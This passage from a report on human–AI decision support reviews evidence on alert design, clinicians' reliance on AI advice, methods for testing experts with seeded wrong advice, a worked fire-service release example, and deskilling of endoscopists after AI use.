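An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28.4%. False alarms therefore cannot be the main reason clinicians held back, unless earlier experience of the tool had left them wary. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without mattering much to the patient, which would explain both the partial compliance and the similar outcomes. Successes may also be too rare to show up in the average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one Penda clinician said she would have missed a child's diagnosis without the tool.

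*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution when an AI appears to improve clinical notes. Health workers in two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan, read an AI's comments and revised the plan. Physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The tool commented on every plan without ranking its comments by severity, and the health workers had less training than the experts such warnings would usually serve.

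### Deterioration alerts and the staff to answer them

The BEACON AI system in the intensive care unit of Bern's university hospital warns that a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a three-month pilot in which clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable. These early alarms gave clinicians almost no information, so the team drew up a rule to silence the system during that hour.

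*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) tested a newer system on past records. Three physicians reviewed 46 of its alerts without knowing which times came from the system and which from real treatment, and judged the timing appropriate in 82.6% of assessments. The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before staff started treatment. This lead time is promising, but the test could not show whether staff who received the alerts would have acted on them.

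Staff also need time to respond to warnings. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a hospital's sepsis alerts, which go to a physician assistant who can check only a limited number of patients per shift. If staff using the system in the threshold table can make 200 checks, a 5% false positive rate gives them 585 warnings, and answering 200 of those in no particular order finds about 31 events. With a 1% rate, they can answer all 172 warnings and find 73 events. Unless staff can rank the longer list by risk, they find more than twice as many events at the 1% rate, even though the system detects fewer.

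### Design choices in order

A designer can make the choices below in order, because each one limits the next. They are based partly on the findings above and partly on inference, and no trial has tested the whole sequence.

1. Trigger. Use a failed expectancy where the system can infer the expert's reading, and a hidden hazard where it cannot. Check early enough for the expert to change course. Penda considered running its check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had explained the plan and were reluctant to take it back. The tool now runs when they move on from a field in the record.
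2. Threshold. Set it from the number of warnings people can answer and the cost of a false one. Run the system silently first and count the warnings that experts would have received. In testing, Penda's tool gave too many red results for gaps in patients' histories, so the team relaxed that standard.
3. Severity levels. Make each level correspond to a measured difference in how often warnings are true, and interrupt people only for the highest. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, 25% of the weakest alerts were true and 66% of the strongest, which is enough of a gap to justify treating them differently.
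4. Wording. Give the fact, the expectation it contradicts, and something to check. People do sometimes act on an alarm without a reason. One of the clinicians Hou and colleagues interviewed said that if your partner's attitude changes, "you don't have to know why". But a partner has earned that trust, and a new system has not.
5. Channel. Choose a sense and a person that are not already busy. A crew talking on the radio may miss a spoken warning, and someone treating a patient may not look at a screen. Record whether each warning actually appeared. In Penda's first month, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen, and investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.
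6. Reply. Ask for the smallest response that shows the expert has considered the warning, such as checking one sign or choosing a reason for overriding it. This is a mild form of cognitive forcing. *SimClinician* (2025) reports that prompts to justify an override have reduced inappropriate prescribing, while alerts that block the work entirely often lead to unsafe workarounds. Test what the reply sets off, too. In an early version of Penda's tool, acknowledging one red pop-up started another check and could bring up the next.
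7. Silence. Hold a warning back when the expert is already acting on the problem, when the data are too incomplete to judge, or when nothing has changed since the expert gave a reason for overriding it. Show that the system is running. Copenhagen's servers were down for about a quarter of the calls in the trial period. Penda added its green tick after clinicians kept waiting for a warning that might still be on its way.

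## Testing the expert and the advisor together

Even after deciding what an advisor shows, when it appears and what triggers its warnings, a designer does not know whether experts will decide better with it. Running it on past cases measures the advisor's own accuracy, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of the experts who use it.

### Why the advisor's accuracy is not enough

The advisors in the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected varied widely in quality. The figures below come from their counts and are listed in order of the advisor's accuracy.

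| What clinicians judged | Advisor alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with advice | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy videos | 83% | 73% | 78% | +4.9 |
| Lesions of the small bowel | 81% | 78% | 80% | +2.6 |
| Knee MRI scans | 80% | 76% | 77% | +1.0 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | +1.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | +9.4 |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 80% | +3.4 |
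| Heart traces (ECGs) | 70% | 59% | 66% | +7.1 |

The two largest gains came from advisors in the bottom half of the table. The knee and spine advisors were almost equally accurate, and so were the clinicians who used them, yet one group gained a point and the other gained nine. The spine study's figure is imprecise because it had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, but the accuracy figures would not have predicted the order of the gains. Under the gain formula, the gain depends on how much the expert's and advisor's errors overlap and how often experts switch, which accuracy figures don't measure.

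An advisor can also change how much work people do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately weaker one. People can also rely on an advisor too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but on average they did no better with its help because they gave its output too little weight.

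It also matters how well the advisor's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared advisors that were each right 66% of the time but differed in this ability, measured as the chance that an advisor is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is useless. Each increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in the pair's accuracy, relative to the better of the person and the AI alone.

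### Five stages

The stages below run from the cheapest and safest to the most expensive. The stopping conditions are suggestions, and each service would need to set its own thresholds before it starts.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with experts | A handful of experts go through past cases with the advice in front of them | Missing cues, unclear wording, actions nobody would take | Experts cannot say what they would check |
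| Timed vignettes | Experts decide short written or recorded cases against the clock, with and without the advisor | Switch rates, missed errors, time to decide | Harmful switches outweigh helpful ones |
| Simulator | Crews work through whole incidents, with radio traffic and other tasks | Whether they see the advice, and whether they still notice changes | They miss changes that crews without the advisor notice |
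| Silent running | The advisor works on live data, but nobody sees its output | Its real error rate, false alarms, gaps in the data, delays | It errs far more often than it did on past cases |
| Limited live use | A few units use it, with staff watching and a quick way to turn it off | Effects on real decisions, and workarounds | Harm passes a limit fixed in advance |

The first stage should use the organisation's own cases, because a vendor's demonstration will contain cases the vendor chose. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists ways to test a tool before buying it, including usability tests, on-site trial installations and scenarios written by the hospital. The review should also produce the answer key for the next stage. Experts who have not seen the advisor's output should grade the possible actions, or the advice will influence the standard it is judged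 by.

A simulator includes what vignettes leave out, chiefly the other work competing for the expert's attention. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) stress-tested a voice-based assistant in deliberately difficult consultations with virtual patients, looking for overreliance as well as better diagnoses. Testers can plant badly wrong advice in both simulators and vignettes because nobody gets hurt, but they should never do so in live use.

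Silent running can begin as soon as the software is stable, since the earlier stages need its figures. It shows how often each kind of disagreement between expert and advisor actually occurs, which a set of chosen cases cannot show. It does not show how people respond to the advice, and it cannot settle cases where the commander's action hid what would otherwise have happened.

In limited live use, a staggered start gives a fairer comparison than a before-and-after count. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, planned a stepped-wedge study of a model that predicts when hospital patients will get worse. In a stepped-wedge study, units begin using the system on different dates, so those still waiting serve as the comparison for those already using it.

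### The main experiment

The timed vignettes are the main experiment, because testers can control whether the advice is right and still collect many decisions from each expert. A seeded error is a wrong piece of advice that testers put in on purpose, to see whether the expert catches it. The experiment needs the following:

- Experts who do the job. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used lay people.
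- The time pressure of the job. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a 10-second countdown, but noted that real pressure in pathology comes from the number of cases waiting. A test for pathologists should therefore use a queue, and one for emergency doctors a patient who gets worse.
- A condition without the advisor, on the same cases.
- Advice of three qualities: right, mildly wrong (a workable action that costs something) and badly wrong (an action that could kill). Some of the badly wrong advice should sound plausible, because experts will catch absurd advice easily.
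- Familiar and unfamiliar cases, sorted by how many of that kind the expert has handled.

A recent experiment illustrates how much depends on these choices. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians online. Each read 21 short descriptions of common adult illnesses, with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, then learned whether it was right and gained or lost ten points. The first four recommendations were right, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong.

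Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, or 16%. The 112 rejections include 26 decisions that ran out of time; without them the rate is 13%. Every wrong recommendation was accepted by at least one participant, even late in the series, when participants had already seen the AI fail many times. One group had 45 seconds per case and accepted 50.5% of the wrong advice, while the other had no time limit and accepted 49.5%. Because the two groups saw different cases, the similar rates do not show that time pressure had no effect.

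The study cannot show how much the wrong advice damaged the nurses' judgment, because nobody judged the cases without advice. Some nurses who accepted it might have made the same mistakes alone. Diagnosis is also not most nurses' job, and the researchers could not verify the participants' credentials. The 50% figure is still a reasonable warning about how often people accept wrong advice.

Other striking figures also lack unaided answers for comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *Pediatric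 Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Each difference combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and the cases on which a tool fails may also be harder. Separating these effects requires unaided answers to the same cases.

Testers must also decide how often the advice should be wrong. If an advisor errs in 5% of live cases, a realistic test would need 1,240 decisions to contain 62 errors. Most tests therefore raise the error rate, and *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the mammography study's rate of 12 in 40 as one reason its figures may not carry over to practice. People who see frequent errors are likely to become more suspicious, so such a test probably overstates the share of errors they would catch in practice. Testers can reduce the problem by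 withholding feedback until the end. They can also give two groups different error rates, such as 10% and 30%, and check whether the group that sees fewer errors misses a larger share of them.

### The first answer and how to do without it

To count switches, testers have to know what the expert thought before seeing the advice. The simplest way is to ask, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. But asking is itself a form of cognitive forcing, and both the veterinary radiologists and the lay puzzle-solvers who answered first followed less of the wrong advice. An advisor that asks for a first answer only in the laboratory will therefore look safer there than it is in practice. It may also look less useful, because people who have committed to an answer reject more of the right advice too.

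Matched groups get round this. Testers score each expert on a few unaided cases, form sets of three people with similar scores and experience, and assign the members of each set at random to one of three conditions:

- The unaided group decides without the advisor.
- The service group uses the advisor exactly as it would appear in service, and nobody asks for a first answer.
- The first-answer group answers, sees the advice, and answers again.

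All three groups decide the same cases. The difference between the unaided and service groups gives net switch rates without anyone having to state a first answer:

net harmful switch rate = (unaided share right − service share right) / unaided share right, on cases with wrong advice

net helpful switch rate = (service share right − unaided share right) / unaided share wrong, on cases with right advice

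Suppose that on the cases with wrong advice, the unaided group is right 80% of the time and the service group 60%. The net harmful switch rate is then 20/80, or 25%. The rate is net because a few people may switch from a wrong answer to the right one. Because it is a group rate, it doesn't show which experts were misled, but the first-answer group's switches do. If that group's final answers are about as good as the service group's, asking for a first answer made little difference and its switch counts are safe to use.

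People also change their minds without being prompted by advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 diagnoses that clinicians made from images and then reconsidered with an AI's help. They corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the advice gave them no obvious reason to change it. These changes were probably slips or second thoughts.

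The gain formula assumes that experts never abandon an answer the advisor shares. But among the 10,580 diagnoses of colorectal lesions in Campagner and colleagues' data, endoscopists corrected 245 answers that they and the advisor had both got wrong, and replaced 173 that both had got right with wrong ones. These changes added a net 72 correct answers, a fifth of the total gain. A test should count such changes separately, and have the first-answer group take a second look at some cases without advice, to measure how often people change their answers anyway.

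In the simulator, testers can often infer the first answer from the expert's actions, such as the first order over the radio, so they don't have to ask for it. But some experts will have a first answer that they haven't acted on yet.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Helpful switch rate | Wrong first answers that experts dropped for right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice |
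| Harmful switch rate | Right first answers that experts dropped for wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice |
| Catch rate | Seeded errors that experts saw and did not follow ÷ seeded errors they saw |
| False rejection rate | Right recommendations that experts rejected ÷ right recommendations they saw |
| Time to decision | Seconds from the key fact to the order: the median, and the share of decisions that missed the deadline |
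| Noticing a change | Planted changes that experts acted on in time ÷ planted changes, and how long they took |

Testers should report the catch rate together with the false rejection rate, because an expert who rejects everything catches every error. The nurses, for example, had a catch rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 16%. Testers should also keep a separate count of advice that the expert never saw, so that errors in it aren't counted as caught.

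The last measure matters most for experts who decide by recognition, because they depend on noticing when a situation no longer fits the pattern they recognized. In a simulated fire, the advisor might correctly recommend an attack from the east side in the second minute, and the wind might turn in the fourth. The test compares how soon commanders with and without the advisor notice the change. If those with the advisor are slower, the advisor has drawn their attention away from the fire, which counting accepted recommendations would not reveal.

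Published studies use other names for some of these measures. Raees and Papangelis call the helpful switch rate "relative AI reliance" and one minus the harmful switch rate "relative self-reliance." Each appears in about half of the studies they reviewed. Their text defines both clearly, but the formulas in their appendix contain misprints.

For decisions that end in a number, such as a dose or a distance, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

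weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who starts at 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30 has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it does not depend on whether the advice was right.

### Measures that mislead

Stated trust is the easiest measure to collect, but it is a poor guide to what people do. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, nurses and physicians rated wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, before they learned which was which, but they still accepted half of the wrong advice. Confidence has the same weakness. The clinicians diagnosing autism tended to feel more confident with the tool than without it, but their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right.

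How often experts agree with an advisor doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. In the ear study, clinicians who disagreed with the AI took its recommendation 79% of the time, and 96% of the diagnoses they accepted this way were correct. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted 66% of all recommendations, and 40% of the ones they accepted were wrong. Eight of the 22 studies in the review report an agreement rate.

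A common way of calculating overreliance also exaggerates it. Some studies take every case with wrong advice and count how often the person's final answer was wrong. In the knee scans, that gives 103 of 306, or 34%. But in 82 of the 103, the radiologist had been wrong before seeing the advice. The harmful switch rate, which is the share of initially right answers that wrong advice overturned, was 21 of 223, or 9%. A team that relied on the first figure might spend months trying to reduce overreliance when most of the errors came from the radiologists' own difficulty with the scans.

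An AI advisor can reduce experts' average error and still make their decisions worse. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI reduced pathologists' average error in estimating the share of tumour cells from about 14 percentage points to 12. But direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so what matters in practice is whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. When pathologists followed the AI across the threshold, they corrected 29 wrong judgments but changed 38 right ones to wrong. Schoeffer (2025) argues that researchers should distinguish reliance from decision quality. The tumour estimates suggest that they should also measure quality by the decision that depends on the estimate.

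### How many seeded errors

Suppose testers expect experts to catch about 80% of seeded errors and want to know the true rate to within 10 points either way, with 95% confidence. The number of independent seeded errors they need is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

"Independent" means that 62 experts see one error each. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, because a careful expert tends to catch most errors and a trusting one tends to miss most. If each expert sees m errors, testers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than two strangers') to 1 (each person catches all or none). The table assumes that r is 0.2, but a real team would estimate r from a pilot.

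| Seeded errors per expert | Seeded errors in total | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 87 | 29 |
| 6 | 124 | 21 |
| 12 | 199 | 17 |

Each added case helps less than the last, and at this value of r a test needs at least 13 experts no matter how many cases it includes. The trauma experiment gave each clinician only about three wrong recommendations, so it provided little evidence about how people handle bad advice. A test also needs many different errors, because showing one seeded error to 62 experts gives a good estimate of how people handle that error but not of how they handle others.

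Testers need about 290 independent decisions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% between them. To show that experts follow badly wrong advice less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 independent cases of such advice, with no expert following it in any of them.

### A release decision

In this invented example, a fire service wants to release an advisor that recommends keeping a crew inside a building or pulling it out. The service knows the type of building from the address, so it counts houses and flats as familiar and everything else as unfamiliar.

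Ninety experienced officers take part in three matched groups of 30. Each officer decides 20 timed cases, ten familiar and ten unfamiliar, and those with the advisor get wrong advice on three cases of each kind. The advisor also runs silently during 1,000 live decisions, and a panel later judges both the commander's choice and the advisor's. Before seeing any results, the service decides to count a harmful switch three times as much as a helpful one, because some harmful switches would keep a crew in a building that is about to collapse.

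The first two rows come from silent running and the next two from the first-answer group. The gains are in percentage points.

| | Familiar buildings | Unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Commander wrong, advisor right | 64 of 800 (8%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Commander right, advisor wrong | 40 of 800 (5%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Helpful switch rate | 20 of 40 (50%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Harmful switch rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
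| Gain, with all switches equal | 8 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = +3.5 | 15 × 0.6 − 18 × 0.4 = +1.8 |
| Gain, with harmful switches × 3 | 4.0 − 1.5 = +2.5 | 9.0 − 21.6 = −12.6 |

If all switches are weighted equally, the advisor improves accuracy everywhere, by about 3.2 points overall. A team that looked only at that figure would release it for every building. With the agreed weights, the advisor still helps in houses and flats, but the loss elsewhere slightly outweighs that benefit, giving an overall result of −0.5. In unfamiliar buildings, the advisor is worth having only if a harmful switch does less than 1.25 times as much harm as a helpful one prevents.

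The case against the advisor in unfamiliar buildings is stronger than the case for it in familiar ones. After accounting for each officer giving several answers, the harmful switch rate in familiar buildings could plausibly be as high as 20% and the helpful rate as low as 35%. Together, those rates would give a weighted gain of −0.2, which is close to zero. In unfamiliar buildings, even the most favourable plausible rates give a loss of about four points.

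The service then checks whether asking for a first answer made the result look better. On the 90 familiar decisions with wrong advice, unaided officers were right 80 times and officers in the service group 64 times, a net harmful switch rate of 20%, or double the first-answer group's. On the 210 with right advice, unaided officers were right 170 times and the service group 194 times, a net helpful rate of 60%. The weighted gain is 8 × 0.6 − 3 × 5 × 0.2, or +1.8 points. This is still positive but smaller than the first-answer group's gain, mostly because of the extra harmful switches.

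Based on these results, the service releases the advisor into limited live use at a few stations, for houses and flats only. It also changes the system to show its recommendation only after the commander's first order, because officers who had already committed to a decision were better at resisting bad advice. For other buildings, the system shows the facts it holds without a recommendation, and the service would test that version separately. Eight harmful switches are too few to tell whether officers would catch a badly wrong "stay inside" as often as a needless "get out". Until the service has more data, a second officer reviews every decision in which the commander drops a first order to pull out, and the service suspends the trial if even one crew stays in danger on the system's advice.

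## Keeping experts able to judge without the advisor

The officers in a release test learned the job before the advisor existed, so their results describe people who can read a building unaided. A few years after release, a service may have fewer such officers. Experts learn to recognise situations by committing to a reading and then finding out how the case turned out. If an advisor classifies each situation first, the expert still attends the fire but gets less of that practice. Experts use the same skill to notice wrong advice, so heavy use of an advisor can weaken the checking that justified keeping a person in the decision.

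*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates three kinds of harm. Deskilling is losing an ability someone already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because the AI does the thinking that would have built it. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's mistakes as if they were good judgment, which can happen at any stage of a career.

Deskilling is the easiest of these to detect and treat, because a veteran has an earlier record to compare with. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that the remedy, at least in principle, is to bring back the practice that the AI displaced. Beginners have no such record, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that sonographers who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never learn to recognize when it is wrong.

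### Whether veterans lose skill

The best evidence on veterans comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, with an average of 27.6 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. It was then active on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

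The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The most common objection is that a heavier workload may have left doctors hurried or tired. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, raised it, noting that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, and it rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity. So the doctors may have been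 no busier than before. The centres used the spare capacity to take patients off the waiting list, and a more serious worry is that these patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed.

Two other features of the data also suggest caution. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. A group that starts unusually high tends to drop back towards the average with or without AI. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. A change in the patients could have lowered both the aided and unaided rates after that.

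Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. This is plausible, because Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on, and a doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may search less when the AI is off. A changed habit would harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it should be quicker to reverse.

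*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after AI is withdrawn. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures in the table count colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm and the Polish ones count those with an adenoma, so only changes along a row are comparable.

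| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection changed significantly between the periods before and after the AI. The experienced group's result is only weakly reassuring, because its margin of error allows for a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had also not helped these doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it.

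Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes that less likely. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. The doctors there also worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline, and those who had been good detectors beforehand improved.

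The Japanese study also has weaknesses. It covers one hospital, and according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the team included developers of the AI. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients examined without the AI and 0.7% of the others. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this gap mainly to differences between the groups that their matching did not remove.

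Of the three studies, one found a loss and two did not, and none randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. Colonoscopy is also mostly about spotting things, so pilots' experience with automation may be closer to the work of a fire commander. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. An expert needs these abilities to check an advisor.

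### When an advisor teaches

Some people perform better on their own after a period of working with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI markers and three who had trained without them. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the doctors, and Norway's beginners kept no clear gain. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who practised stitching with an AI showing them an expert's path also did better than a control group when they worked without it.

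The form of help seems to matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews an experiment in high school mathematics in which access to an ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, only the senior ones did better than the control group in a later task without AI. The juniors showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or badly. The experimenters attribute this to the AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

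This would explain why doctors might learn from a polyp marker. The marker highlights a place on the screen, the doctor examines it, and a pathologist later reports what was there, so the doctor gets both a cue and an outcome. An advisor that says "pull the crew out" gives neither, because the commander does not learn which sign mattered, and once the crew is outside nobody learns whether staying would have been safe.

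### Unaided cases and first answers

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that some shift of skill is harmless, because doctors can spend the freed attention on other parts of the job. They want hospitals to protect the skills needed when the AI is missing or misleading. Their proposals include "deliberate AI-off practice" in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI.

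Switching the advisor off occasionally may not be enough to preserve experts' skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did 47% of colonoscopies without it. If the drop there was a real loss of skill, working without AI on almost half of cases did not prevent it.

Withholding a useful advisor also leads to more wrong decisions. If the advisor raises accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, as it did for the expert and advisor who were each right 85% of the time, then leaving one case in ten unaided means about 26 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 cases. A service can avoid most of these errors by having the expert decide first and showing the advice only when the two disagree. The expert then practises on every case, and the advisor can still catch mistakes. This is a reason to have the expert decide first even where showing the advice first is slightly faster. Experts can practise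 entirely without the AI in simulators, where a wrong decision hurts nobody.

### Feedback on outcomes

The easiest feedback for a computer to give is whether the expert agreed with it. Penda gave its clinicians this kind of feedback by comparing them with their peers on a score that rewarded agreement whether or not the warning was right. Penda's red warnings about the choice of tests did not pick out errors, so a clinician who tried to raise that part of the score would be learning to agree with the tool.

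Feedback on outcomes takes more work. An emergency department could send each doctor a weekly list of the patients they sent home and what happened to them. A fire service could send the investigator's report on where the fire started to the officer who first judged it. When the expert's action makes it impossible to tell what would have happened otherwise, a panel that hasn't seen the advice can judge the decision from the record. Feedback should show the expert's first reading, the advice and the outcome side by side, because an expert who was right to disagree with the advisor needs to know that as much as one who was wrong.

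### Training on the advisor's errors

Experts can learn to recognise an advisor's failures from cases with known results, provided the failures follow a pattern. With the diversion aid that sent pilots to Hanover, for example, a pilot can learn that when an airport closes, the aid's first choice may be about to fill up. A trainer can collect such patterns from silent running and from overrides that turned out to be right.

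In a letter printed beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov ask for something similar in endoscopy. They want specific training on early cancers and on serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. They fear that doctors who follow the AI's markers will miss lesions it does not mark.

The cases used to train experts need to include correct advice, mixed in at random with the wrong advice, or experts will learn to reject everything. Examples alone may not be enough. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, some nurses and physicians still accepted wrong advice despite getting feedback after every case. Trainers can probably help by naming the pattern of error and the sign that reveals it.

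### Comparing a trainee's reading with a panel's

ShadowBox is a scenario training method from Klein's present company. Klein and colleagues built it on the recognition-primed decision model to add patterns to a trainee's experience. The trainee works through a written or filmed incident that stops at several points, and at each one ranks a few options and writes down why. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why.

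The house with the hidden basement fire would make a good scenario. It might pause after the first attempt with the hose so that trainees can choose which sign matters most: the flames in the kitchen, the heat in the living room or the quiet. A trainee might choose the flames, while the panel would probably choose the heat and the quiet together. The exercise would give the trainee some exposure to a rare pattern without waiting years for such a fire.

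The company's short description of the method gives no results, so a service that adopts it should test its trainees on new scenarios before and after the training. A panel can also be wrong, and a trainee who learns to match it will share its mistakes. Scenarios based on incidents with a known outcome reduce that risk.

A service should record its expert panel's judgments on a set of scenarios before it releases an advisor, because judgments from experts who learned the job unaided will be harder to get later. Trainees can then work through the same scenarios with the advisor's recommendation added, sometimes a wrong one, and compare their decision whether to accept it with the panel's judgment.

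### What to log after release

The table lists what a service would need to record to notice a loss of skill. The entries are inferences from the evidence above, and the warning signs are reasons to investigate.

| What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Each override, with the expert's reason and the eventual outcome | Overrides become rarer although the advisor errs as often as before |
| Seconds from the advice appearing to the expert accepting it | Many acceptances are quicker than anyone could read the advice |
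| Performance on unaided cases and drills | Scores fall, or people who joined after release score well below those who joined earlier |
| The version of the advisor and of its display | A change in any other row coincides with a new version |

Unaided performance is the hardest of these to measure on live work. A hospital would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and another 810 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. The Polish study averaged 76 per doctor across both periods. A hospital can therefore track a whole department this way but not one doctor, and a fire service cannot do it at all. Drills on recorded cases with known answers give a usable result sooner.

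A service should repeat the timed test of experts and advisor together, on a smaller scale, after any of these changes:

- a new version of the model, or a new threshold, wording or schedule for the advice
- a new sensor or data source, or the loss of an old one
- a new kind of case, such as a building material the advisor's records do not cover
- an override rate or drill score outside limits that the service set before release
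- enough staff turnover that most users never did the job without the advisor

### What a model update does to the experts

An update can make an advisor more accurate and still lead experts to worse decisions. Experts who have used an advisor for a year know roughly where it fails, but an update changes this, and nothing on the screen shows them where it now fails.

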